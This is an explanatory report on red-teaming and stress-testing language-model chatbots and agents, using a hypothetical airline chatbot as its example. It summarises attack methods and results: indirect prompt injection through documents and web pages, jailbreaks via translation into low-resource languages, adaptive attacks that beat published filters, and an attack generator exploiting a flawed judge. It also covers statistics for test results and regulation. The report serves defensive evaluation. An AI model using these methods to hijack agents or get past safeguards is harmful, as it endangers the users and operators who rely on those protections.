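A tool that searches for attacks can give different results each time. In *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), language models attacked the same vulnerable software in 400 runs. Gemini Flash-Lite broke in completely in 85% of its runs. GPT-4o-mini did so in 56%, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs, so it would be better for finding as many weaknesses as possible. The target was ordinary software, but a chatbot's answers vary too, so one search that finds nothing is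 weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

### When the judge is wrong

Successful attacks are rare, so even a fairly accurate judge can produce mostly false reports. Suppose a tool makes 10,000 attempts, of which 50 really succeed. The judge recognizes 45 of these, but it also wrongly accepts 2% of the 9,950 failures, or 199. The tool reports 244 successes, and only 18% of them are real. The reported attack success rate is 2.4%, while the true rate is 0.5%.

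In a loop, the error also affects what the tool tries next. The generator gets the same reward for a false success as for a real one, so it will mostly try whatever the judge wrongly counts as a success. In one experiment in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the attacking program could choose both the text it wanted the target to produce and the prompt around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, which made the target likely to echo it. The resulting high scores were almost useless for assessing the defence.

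The choice of judge can also decide who wins a contest. *RedTWIZ* (2025) reports on a tournament in which a program for finding flaws in code approved most of the accepted attacks. Human judges accepted far fewer, and none against one of the five defenders. A team's rank therefore depended largely on the program. This doesn't prove that the program was wrong, because it and the human judges may have been checking for different kinds of failure.

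If payment records don't show whether an attack worked, somebody has to read a sample of the judge's decisions. The sample should include attacks the judge marked as unsuccessful, because a judge that misses successful attacks makes the chatbot look safer than it is.

### Thousands of copies of one attack

Automated attacks can also be repetitive, as the first large study of them showed. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues had one language model write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. A classifier labelled 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) offensive. The team then trained the question-writing model to provoke offensive replies, and one version did so more than 40% of the time. But 78% of that version's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible often drew an offensive reply.

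He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, measured how such repetition affects a defence. Two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, tried to hijack a small model, Qwen3-4B, by hiding instructions in the data it read. The team retrained one copy of the model on PISmith's successful attacks and another on RL-Hammer's, then tested both copies on 40 tasks with three kinds of attack that weren't in their training. The last row gives the result for the worst of the three. The attack counts are from Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

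| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate before retraining | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Attack success rate after retraining | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith found far more attacks, but the model retrained on them was easier to hijack. He and colleagues attribute this partly to PISmith reusing the same few strategies, such as telling the model that the user's task is finished. Both programs have a feature meant to encourage variety, but it measures differences in wording, which an attacker can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The gap in the last row, 19 tasks against 11, could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried.

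Their own program sorts successful attacks by strategy and earns an extra reward for using a new one. Against models trained on its attacks, attackers succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks, even when they kept rewriting their instructions for around 250 tries. The airline can apply the idea without training a model by asking its testers how many different methods worked and counting 500 versions of the same plea as one finding.

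Problems like these may be why 11 of the 15 red-teamers in Ren and colleagues' study had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

### From paid workers to prize contests

In the first large study with a crowd, also from 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected 38,961 attacks from 324 crowd workers in the United States. Models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types showed no clear trend. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks.

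In August 2023, 2,244 people tested language models from eight companies at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. Each had 50 minutes to work on a list of 21 challenges, and together they held more than 17,000 conversations. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a critique, based partly on this event, that red-teaming can't effectively assess the harms that arise when people use AI in society. This is a fair criticism of short public events, where a visitor can get a chatbot to state something false but can't find out what happens to people who rely on it for months.

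Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests with cash prizes in which people attack AI agents inside simulated companies. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers its contest of March and April 2025, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covers a later one.

| | 2025 contest | Later contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
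| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The prizes come to about $3 per success in the first contest and $5 in the second, not counting the cost of building the simulations and judging the entries. In 2025, attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that the agent would read, such as a web page. At the airline, an attacker could hide instructions in a document attached to a complaint.

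AI systems judged the 2025 entries first, and human experts heard appeals. Appeals correct only some of the errors, because participants have no reason to appeal when a judge wrongly counts their failed attack as a success.

The later contest allowed only indirect attacks, and in nearly all scenarios the agent's final answer also had to hide what had happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures aren't estimates of how often real attacks work, because participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, which a real attacker usually can't, and they chose which models and tasks to spend time on. A few skilled people again had a large influence.

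When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks, many failed even against the model they had fooled. Attacks that had beaten a strong model worked best on others. The 44 selected attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on the other models in the contest, but none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B succeeded on Opus. A company reusing contest attacks should therefore ask for the ones that beat the strongest models.

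Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on October 20, 2026. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the first challenge offered $300,000, the company's largest prize pool so far, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, but attacking an agent takes more technical skill than tricking a chatbot. The company's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in more of them. Participants may use AI agents, but a person has to direct each one, and the platform bars anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

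Most companies have less to spend than these sponsors, and a bounty can take a lot of effort and produce few results. In a bounty on one of Anthropic's biosecurity filters, testers worked 430 hours over more than seven weeks. They found a serious way past the filter for only one of eight test questions, and weaker ways for three others.

### Do people still find more than programs?

Two comparisons from 2025 had mixed results. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, a search program and people competing for $20,000 in prizes both tried to hijack agents in 29 scenarios. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 security puzzles, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal a secret or break a rule.

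Two examples from 2026 involve programs that AI developers built to test their own models. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* covers OpenAI's GPT-Red. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！* (2026), cover Anthropic's Anvil.

| Test | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking agents in 29 scenarios, 2025 | 100% together, 75% for the best individual | 69% |
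| Solving security puzzles, 2025 | 47.6% | 69.5% |
| Attacking OpenAI's models, 2026 | 13% | 84% |
| Getting past biosecurity safeguards, 2026 | Better in 0 of 24 tests | Better in 23, equal in 1 |

The 100% in the first row overstates the human lead because a scenario counted as solved if any participant solved it, while the program had one try at each. The fairer comparison is between 75% and 69%, a difference of about two scenarios. Only two other people attempted all 29 scenarios, and the program beat both.

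The second row probably overstates the advantage of programs. Mulla and colleagues had to guess from users' behaviour who was using one. They counted sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the comparison is partly between users who persisted and users who gave up. People who can write such a program may also be better at the puzzles. People who succeeded by hand were faster, taking a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for those using programs.

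In February 2026, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr wrote in *Learning to Inject* that the strongest prompt injection methods still relied on people. By the end of the year this was no longer true at the leading developers. Besides the results in the table, Anvil needed 435 requests to find its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning, while human experts needed about 102,200. It also broke the safeguards in all 24 of its cybersecurity tests, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours on each. So people no longer have the advantage in finding attacks on current models, at least compared with a program as good as Anvil. An airline using a free tool on a small budget can't assume it will get similar results.

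In all four comparisons, somebody had told the attackers what to achieve. The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.6 Sol, which it trained against GPT-Red, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Yet most of Devanathan and colleagues' support agents, which ran on the same model, gave in to a polite request. A polite request isn't a prompt injection, so a program trained to find injections is unlikely to try one. Somebody first has to realize that politeness might be a problem, and then a program can write a thousand variants.

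### Languages and local knowledge

Testers who work only in English can miss failures that are easy to find in other languages. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues used a translation program to put 520 harmful English requests into languages with little training text, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. Newer models may do better, but testers can easily repeat the test because a program can do the translating.

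Prompts translated from English cover only the harms that English speakers thought of. In late 2024, Singapore's government organized an exercise in which experts from nine Asian countries looked for cultural stereotypes in four language models. More of their successful attempts were in regional languages than in English. An outsider may not recognize such stereotypes, and an automated judge may also miss them if its developers tested it mainly in English.

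Local knowledge matters for ordinary service as well. Many Indonesians have only one name, for example, and a chatbot that requires a surname may lock them out of their own bookings. A tester in Jakarta would probably check for this early.

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* argues that no internal team can fully supply the languages, regional understanding and specialist skills that testing now needs. In July 2026, Microsoft set up an External Red Team Alliance to bring them in. The alliance consists of a network of specialists who can join Microsoft's exercises and gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The University of Washington's lab received $25,000, according to Pistorius (2026), and NYU (2026) announced the same amount. If all 18 labs received as much, the total would be $450,000, one and a half times the prize money in Gray Swan's latest contest.

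The gifts have no conditions, so the labs can study what they like and don't have to test Microsoft's products. This protects their independence, but any benefit to the products will come mainly from the network of specialists. Microsoft bases its case for local testers on its experience, and the announcement includes no count of failures that these testers found and its own team had missed.

The airline can get some of the same benefit for much less money by using the gate and call-centre staff it already has in the countries it flies to. They could write complaints in their own languages, the way passengers there write them, and say whether the chatbot's answers are correct and polite. A program could then produce variants of the complaints the chatbot handled badly, and the same staff could check that a sample of the variants still makes sense.

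## What can test results show, and what can they not?

If a tester gets an airline's chatbot to pay an undeserved refund and a colleague can repeat it, the chatbot has a weakness, however many other tests it passed. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of result an "existence proof", and it needs no statistics. If no tester gets the refund, the chatbot may be safe, or the testers may have tried the wrong things or given up too early. A company does need statistics to say how often its chatbot fails, especially if it hasn't seen a failure yet.

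### What no failures in 300 tests means

Suppose the airline draws 300 messages at random from last month's, and the chatbot handles them all correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. A rate of 0.1% would give a clean result 74% of the time, so the test can't rule that rate out. A rate of 2% would give one only 0.2% of the time. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with n clean tests, statisticians usually set the chance at 5%:

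(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model has no failures in 300 tests, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to about 100 failures in every 10,000 messages. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

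Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when many were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that refuses them all could still fail on 0.57% of such prompts, or one in 174. The table shows the chance that a model with a known failure rate passes every test.

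| True failure rate | 250 tests | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

A clean result can still be strong evidence if a worse model would have failed often. Kaur compares a model that fails 1% of the time with one that fails half as often. In 520 tests, the worse model should fail about five times. If there are no failures, the odds that the tested model is the better one rise about 14-fold. Even one failure raises those odds, because the worse model would probably have failed more often. But if the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result raises the odds by a factor of only 1.3, and a single failure lowers them by a factor of 1.5.

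Random testing is impractical for very rare harms. If the failure rate is below about one in 70,000, finding no failures in 100,000 tests less than doubles the odds that the model is the safer of the two. Kaur concludes that larger test sets won't help with such harms and that developers need other kinds of evidence.

The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 300 messages are 30 complaints in ten wordings each, the chatbot will tend to get all ten versions of a complaint right or all ten wrong. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by:

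1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of tests in each group, and ρ measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the 300 tests give about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%.

The limit covers only messages like those in the sample. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 messages that people had sent to real chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of the real messages were ordinary requests, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks.

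### Why the limit doesn't apply to an attacker

If one odd wording always gets a refund but appears in only one in a million ordinary messages, a random sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it. The 1% limit will still be correct for random messages, but a thief who discovers the wording will use it every time, so his success rate will be 100%.

Red-teamers search for weaknesses as an attacker would, but their attempts aren't random or independent, because each one builds on the last. Kaur therefore counts a whole campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred messages. To repeat the trial, a different person has to start again without knowing what the first one learned. If five such campaigns all fail, the exact version of the rule of three still allows a success rate of up to 45% for a sixth campaign of the same kind, and this limit doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker.

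A failed campaign is more informative if the company knows what the red team can find. Kaur recommends testing the team on a system with a known weakness. In a hypothetical case where the team breaks 90% of weak systems and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. If the team also breaks 85% of acceptable systems, it multiplies them by only 1.5. The airline could give its testers an old version of the chatbot that still pays out after a polite request, without telling them about the flaw. If they don't find it, their failure to break the new version is only weak evidence that the new version is acceptable.

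### What happens when an attacker can try again

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, but real attempts usually aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a test by the security company Gray Swan. Strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with 100. They were probably lower because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so an attacker soon succeeds on the easy ones and further attempts on the hard ones mostly fail.

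The best attack method for a single attempt may not be the best for many. For example, one method might work half the time on 10 of 100 requests and never on the others, while a second works 2% of the time on every request. On a single attempt, the first has a success rate of 5% and the second 2%. After 100 attempts at each request, the first will have succeeded on about 10 requests and the second on about 87. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) found a reversal of this kind among real attack methods. It proposes making a few attempts at every request and using the spread of the results to predict the success rate for many attempts.

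Some attempts also take more computing power than others. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore plots attackers' success rate against the computing power they have used, and reports how much they need to succeed half the time.

The airline can limit the number of attempts, for example by transferring a customer to an employee after refusing three refund requests. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, a thief then has about a 3% chance per account, but he can open more accounts.

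### Why success rates from different studies are hard to compare

Success rates from two studies may not be comparable if the studies allowed different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the older one on a single answer. If each answer has just a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will be. In their own test, Chouldechova and colleagues sent each request to a Llama 2 model 50 times with no jailbreak, with the model set to vary its answers a lot. They got at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests. In an earlier study, which used a different judge, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88%.

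Studies also disagree about what is harmful. That earlier study used 160 supposedly forbidden requests, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked its ten requests about politics against OpenAI's rules. One was clearly forbidden, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Answering the last two doesn't make a model unsafe, but the earlier study counted each answer as a successful attack.

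A judge's errors can favour one model over another, even when the same judge scores both. Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge classifies about 80% of each model's answers correctly. If it mostly errs by missing harmful answers from the first model and flagging harmless ones from the second, the measured success rates may be 46% for the first and 60% for the second. Similarly, two common judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's refusals as harmful answers.

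Attack success rates also depend on where people use the model. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, they succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. A single rate for this model is therefore incomplete without the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards in place.

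Even if two tests match in all these respects, they must be large to detect a small change in the failure rate. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700 prompts for each version of the model. A tester using AdvBench's 520 prompts would miss such an improvement more than three-quarters of the time.

### Old prompts and new ones: ten guard models

A model's score can depend heavily on the choice of prompts. In Young's test of ten guard models, Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones. The test used 1,445 prompts in 21 categories. The public prompts were about 800 harmful prompts from published collections and 500 harmless messages. Young wrote the 145 new prompts, 135 harmful and ten harmless.

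This difference in the mix distorts the comparison. A filter that passed everything would score 38% on the public prompts and 7% on the new ones, a drop of 32 points unrelated to novelty. The share of harmful prompts that each model caught is a fairer measure. Young doesn't report it separately for the two sets, but it can be estimated from his totals. The ranges cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts.

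| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 83–84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

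The three best models had much lower accuracy and detection rates on the new prompts. LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy also fell, by 26 points, but its detection rate barely changed. Young recommends considering Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B because of its small drop, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and passed only 66% of the harmless ones.

The mix also affects another of Young's findings, that smaller guard models can outscore larger ones from the same family. LlamaGuard-3-1B scored 59.9% overall and LlamaGuard-3-8B 48.4%. The smaller model caught more harmful prompts, but it passed only 64% of the harmless ones, compared with 97% for the larger. At the airline, where 2% of messages are harmful, the smaller model would be about 64% accurate at these rates and the larger one about 96%.

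Young's suspicion that the public prompts had leaked into Qwen3Guard's training data is plausible, because many of them had been online since 2022 or 2023. But the new prompts were also harder. On average, the ten models let through 87% of the harmful requests that he had presented as ordinary business. The public prompts also varied a lot in difficulty, so being public clearly doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. The models let through 46% of the jailbreaks collected from real users, but no more than about 24% in any category of JailbreakBench, which mostly contains blunt requests.

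Difficulty therefore probably explains a large part of the drop. It doesn't easily explain why Qwen3Guard, the best model on public prompts, caught fewer of the new ones than Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B, which had a similar false alarm rate. The public prompts may have been in Qwen3Guard's training data, or the model may have learned to recognize their style. A tester could separate these explanations by writing new requests as blunt as the public ones and rewriting the public requests in a business setting. If Qwen3Guard caught the new blunt requests but missed the rewritten ones, the cause would be style rather than leaked prompts.

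Young also found a failure that doesn't show up in an accuracy score. Two guard models sometimes wrote the harmful text they had been asked to judge, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. A program identified these responses, and Young checked only a sample by hand. If the airline's software looks only for a verdict and blocks the message when there is none, nobody will see that text. If it treats a missing verdict as a pass, the message reaches the chatbot.

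### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test set becomes easier to pass once developers know what is in it. They can train a defence on the same attacks or keep adjusting it until those attacks fail, but real attackers will then use different ones.

*The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero in their own tests. When attackers adapted to each defence, most of the 12 failed more than 90% of the time.

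Defences of every type in the study failed. Against two defences that add instructions or markers to the model's input, attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time on a fixed test but over 95% of the time when the attackers were adaptive. For a model trained to resist known injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Attackers got past three of four separate filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defence relied on a check that the attacker wasn't supposed to know about. It failed 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked and 95% of the time when they did.

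These results are for very capable attackers. The researchers assumed plenty of computing power and, for the filters, let the attacking program see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a thief using the airline's chat window wouldn't see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break, and they warn against ranking the defences by these figures because the tests differed. They also consider filters useful against unskilled attackers. The airline can therefore keep its filter, but a low success rate on a published list of attacks may not hold against someone who studies the filter.

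### Have any defences held up?

Leading models have become much harder to hijack since then, although testers still find attacks that work. Dziemian (2026) wrote in March that none of the 13 models in Gray Swan's contest was immune to hidden instructions. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against a later model, Claude Opus 5, in 129 web-browsing scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8.

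The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate in the browser test at about 2.3%, but only for attacks drawn at random from the same source as the 129 tested. The general test shows that some attacks still work elsewhere.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, commented on a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts had failed. He thinks AI developers' training makes injections much harder to carry out. He still advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. This gives the airline another reason to have the booking system check every payment.

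### Is red-teaming "security theater"?

Critics call a safety measure "security theater" when it reassures people without making them much safer. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by Michael Feffer and colleagues, applies the phrase to red-teaming when companies and regulators present it as an answer to every risk of AI. The paper doesn't say that red-teaming is useless.

One study examined six red-team exercises from 2022 and 2023, on models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and at the DEF CON hacker conference. All six found harmful behaviour, but none led to a decision to hold back a model. Only half of the reports gave specific examples of their findings, and none gave the full cost. Companies often didn't explain what they had fixed or whether the fix had worked. Testers with little time sometimes kept attacking the same weak spot because it was easy, and left harder risks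 untested.

No exercise in the sample stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. A company can fix a problem before launch instead of cancelling, and one that does cancel a product because of red-teaming may never publish the results, which would keep the exercise out of the sample. The missing information about repairs is a more serious problem, because without it outsiders can't tell whether an exercise made the product safer.

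But in all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that other tests seemed to have missed. Findings can also lead to repairs, as they did in Microsoft's work on the Phi-3 models. Feffer and colleagues report that after researchers got ChatGPT to reveal parts of its training data, OpenAI changed the system to make this less likely. However, they call this a rare exception and say that most of the weaknesses researchers had published were still there.

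Majumdar and colleagues similarly consider red-teaming "performative" if a company has no process for recording findings, fixing the most serious problems and checking that the fixes don't cause new ones. They accept that a company won't fix everything.

The paper proposes extending red-teaming to a system's whole life, in seven stages from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the airline's red team would ask whether a chatbot should pay refunds at all. During design, the team would ask how passengers might misuse the chatbot or come to rely on it too much. At retirement, the team would check what happens to stored conversations and to passengers with open claims. The team can ask these questions without attacking the chatbot, and doing so can prevent problems that are expensive to fix later.

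Widening red-teaming to cover planning and retirement might make the term even vaguer, though. Feffer and colleagues complain that companies already use it for too many different activities. Majumdar and colleagues support wider exercises with arguments and examples, but don't measure whether they find more problems. They also admit that methods from computer security may not transfer fully to AI, whose behaviour is partly random. The airline can follow their advice and avoid the vagueness by asking broad questions but reporting each test separately, with its own goal and result.

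### What a credible report should disclose

Feffer and colleagues list four things every report should include: the resources the exercise used, whether it met its goals, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests the system has had. Kaur adds the figures a reader needs to weigh a clean result. The table combines their lists with points from Chouldechova and colleagues and a few from earlier sections. The airline's entries are invented.

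| What to disclose | The airline's entry |
|---|---|
| Version and safeguards | Chatbot 3.2 with its filter on and a copy of the booking system |
| What counts as a failure | Any payment that the rules don't allow |
| What nobody tested | Photos, and languages other than English |
| Who attacked and what they knew | Eight people working separately, four with access to the refund rules |
| Result on random messages | 0 failures in 600, so below 0.5% with 95% confidence |
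| Result of attacks | 2 of 8 campaigns got a refund, one on the 3rd attempt and one on the 41st |
| How the testers judged success | Payment records |
| Known weakness used as a check | 7 of the 8 people found it |
| Valid requests refused | 5 of 100 |
| Cost | 160 hours of work |
| Repairs and new tests | Payment check added, after which 1 of 40 new variants worked |
| Other tests | Accuracy on last month's messages, and typing errors |

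The airline also has to say what it is counting. In Anthropic's report on Claude 2, the model gave a harmful response to four of 328 prompts. But the testers had collected five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and the report doesn't give the number of harmful responses among them. Users would need that number because they receive individual responses. Even so, Kaur found no other harm rate in nine developers' documents with exact numbers of both failures and tests.

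Developers differ in what they publish about repeated prompt injection attempts. According to VentureBeat's comparison of documents from spring 2026, Anthropic gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one test, and covered four kinds of use. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use. Google published no prompt injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Companies have a good reason to keep some details secret until a weakness is fixed, because thieves could use a working attack. This doesn't justify withholding success rates, costs or a list of what nobody tested. Other companies that use the same language model may have the same weakness. Majumdar and colleagues therefore want standard forms for reporting flaws, centres that pass the reports to everyone affected, and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith. The airline could tell the developer of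 its language model at once that the model gives in to polite requests, and publish the figures once the payment check is working.

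## Who requires these tests, and when must they be repeated?

Whether a company must run stress tests depends on its industry, where it does business and what its model does. Some of the rules are laws, others are supervisors' guidance on good practice or technical standards that companies can choose to follow, and a few are only promises. As of December 2026, almost none of them require an airline to stress-test a customer-service chatbot, but several contain ideas that the airline can use.

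| Rule | Kind | What it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 | Guidance | Models used by US banks | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance | The same, except generative and agentic AI | Current, not enforceable |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Law | High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Law | The most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 |
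| EU AI Act, new bans in Article 5 | Law | Systems that make sexual images without consent, or child abuse images | In force since December 2, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42119-7 | Standard | Red-teaming of any AI system | Unfinished |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Six US companies | First deadlines on December 31, 2026 |

### What bank supervisors recommend

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much an investment could lose, so they had formal model validation long before chatbots. In 2011, two US bank supervisors, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), set out what they expected in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's cover letter.

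The guidance recommends changing a model's inputs slightly and checking that the output stays within an expected range. An unexpectedly large change can mean that the model is unstable. A small change in income may rightly move an applicant's estimated risk of default a little, but if an extra $10 moves it from 4% to 9%, the bank should find out why. The guidance also recommends changing several inputs at once to see how they interact, and trying extreme values to find the limits beyond which the model stops working. A bank that finds such a limit should consider changing the model, relying on it less, restricting its use or developing a new approach.

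On April 17, 2026, the two supervisors and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) no longer mentions small input changes or extreme values. It also drops the recommendation to review every model at least once a year, and lets the timing depend on the model and how the bank uses it. The supervisors expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

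Supervisors won't criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance, although they can still act if poor control of its models leads it to break the law or adopt unsafe practices. A bank that already runs these tests therefore has no reason to stop, but a validation team that wants to start can no longer cite a passage recommending them.

SR 26-2 leaves out generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The supervisors call both "novel and rapidly evolving". At banks that use a small classifier to check their chatbots' replies for accidental financial advice, the classifier may well fall under the guidance even though the chatbot doesn't. Banks still have to choose suitable controls for the chatbot themselves. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the supervisors plan to ask for information about how banks use these kinds of AI,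 which could lead to further guidance.

### What effective challenge demands

Both versions include the principle of "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model, identify its limits and get it changed where necessary. The conditions for this in the 2011 version are incentives, competence and influence. Those in the 2026 version are nearly the same: expertise, independence and enough standing in the organization to bring about change.

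If the airline applies all of this, the people who validate its chatbot shouldn't build or run it, or earn more if it passes. They need to understand both language models and the refund rules, since someone who knows only one will miss failures that involve the other. They also need explicit authority to question the developers and take problems to senior managers.

Influence is the hardest condition to check from outside. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for cases in which a bank changed a model, or how it used one, because of validation. If the airline's team has written 40 reports in three years and nothing has changed, probably nobody has to act on its findings, though the chatbot may have been excellent throughout.

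Effective challenge doesn't require a separate department for every test. Under the 2011 guidance, developers could do some of the validation themselves if an independent person reviewed it critically and did further work. Under the 2026 guidance, too, the rigour of the review matters more than how the organization is structured. At the airline, the developers could run the typing-error tests because they have the software. The validation team would then check a sample of the altered messages and add tests the developers hadn't thought of.

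The team's findings should also affect whether the bank can use the model. Under the 2011 guidance, if validation found serious faults, a bank should keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight limits, until the faults were fixed. The new guidance is looser on this point. A bank with an urgent need may start using a model before validation is complete, provided that it pays more attention to the model's limitations and considers controls such as closer monitoring.

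### Which EU duties apply now

The EU AI Act sets legal duties that depend on how much harm a system could do. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, which include software for decisions such as hiring and AI that serves as a safety part in certain products. One paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from contact with people, so it covers typing errors and edge cases. Another paragraph requires them to withstand outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, for example with adversarial inputs.

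Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. It leaves measurement methods to later work, which the Commission is supposed to encourage. Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, find shortcomings in Article 15 and in the article on general-purpose models. They want to bring the legal terms closer to the ones researchers use, so that developers can tell which experiments would show compliance.

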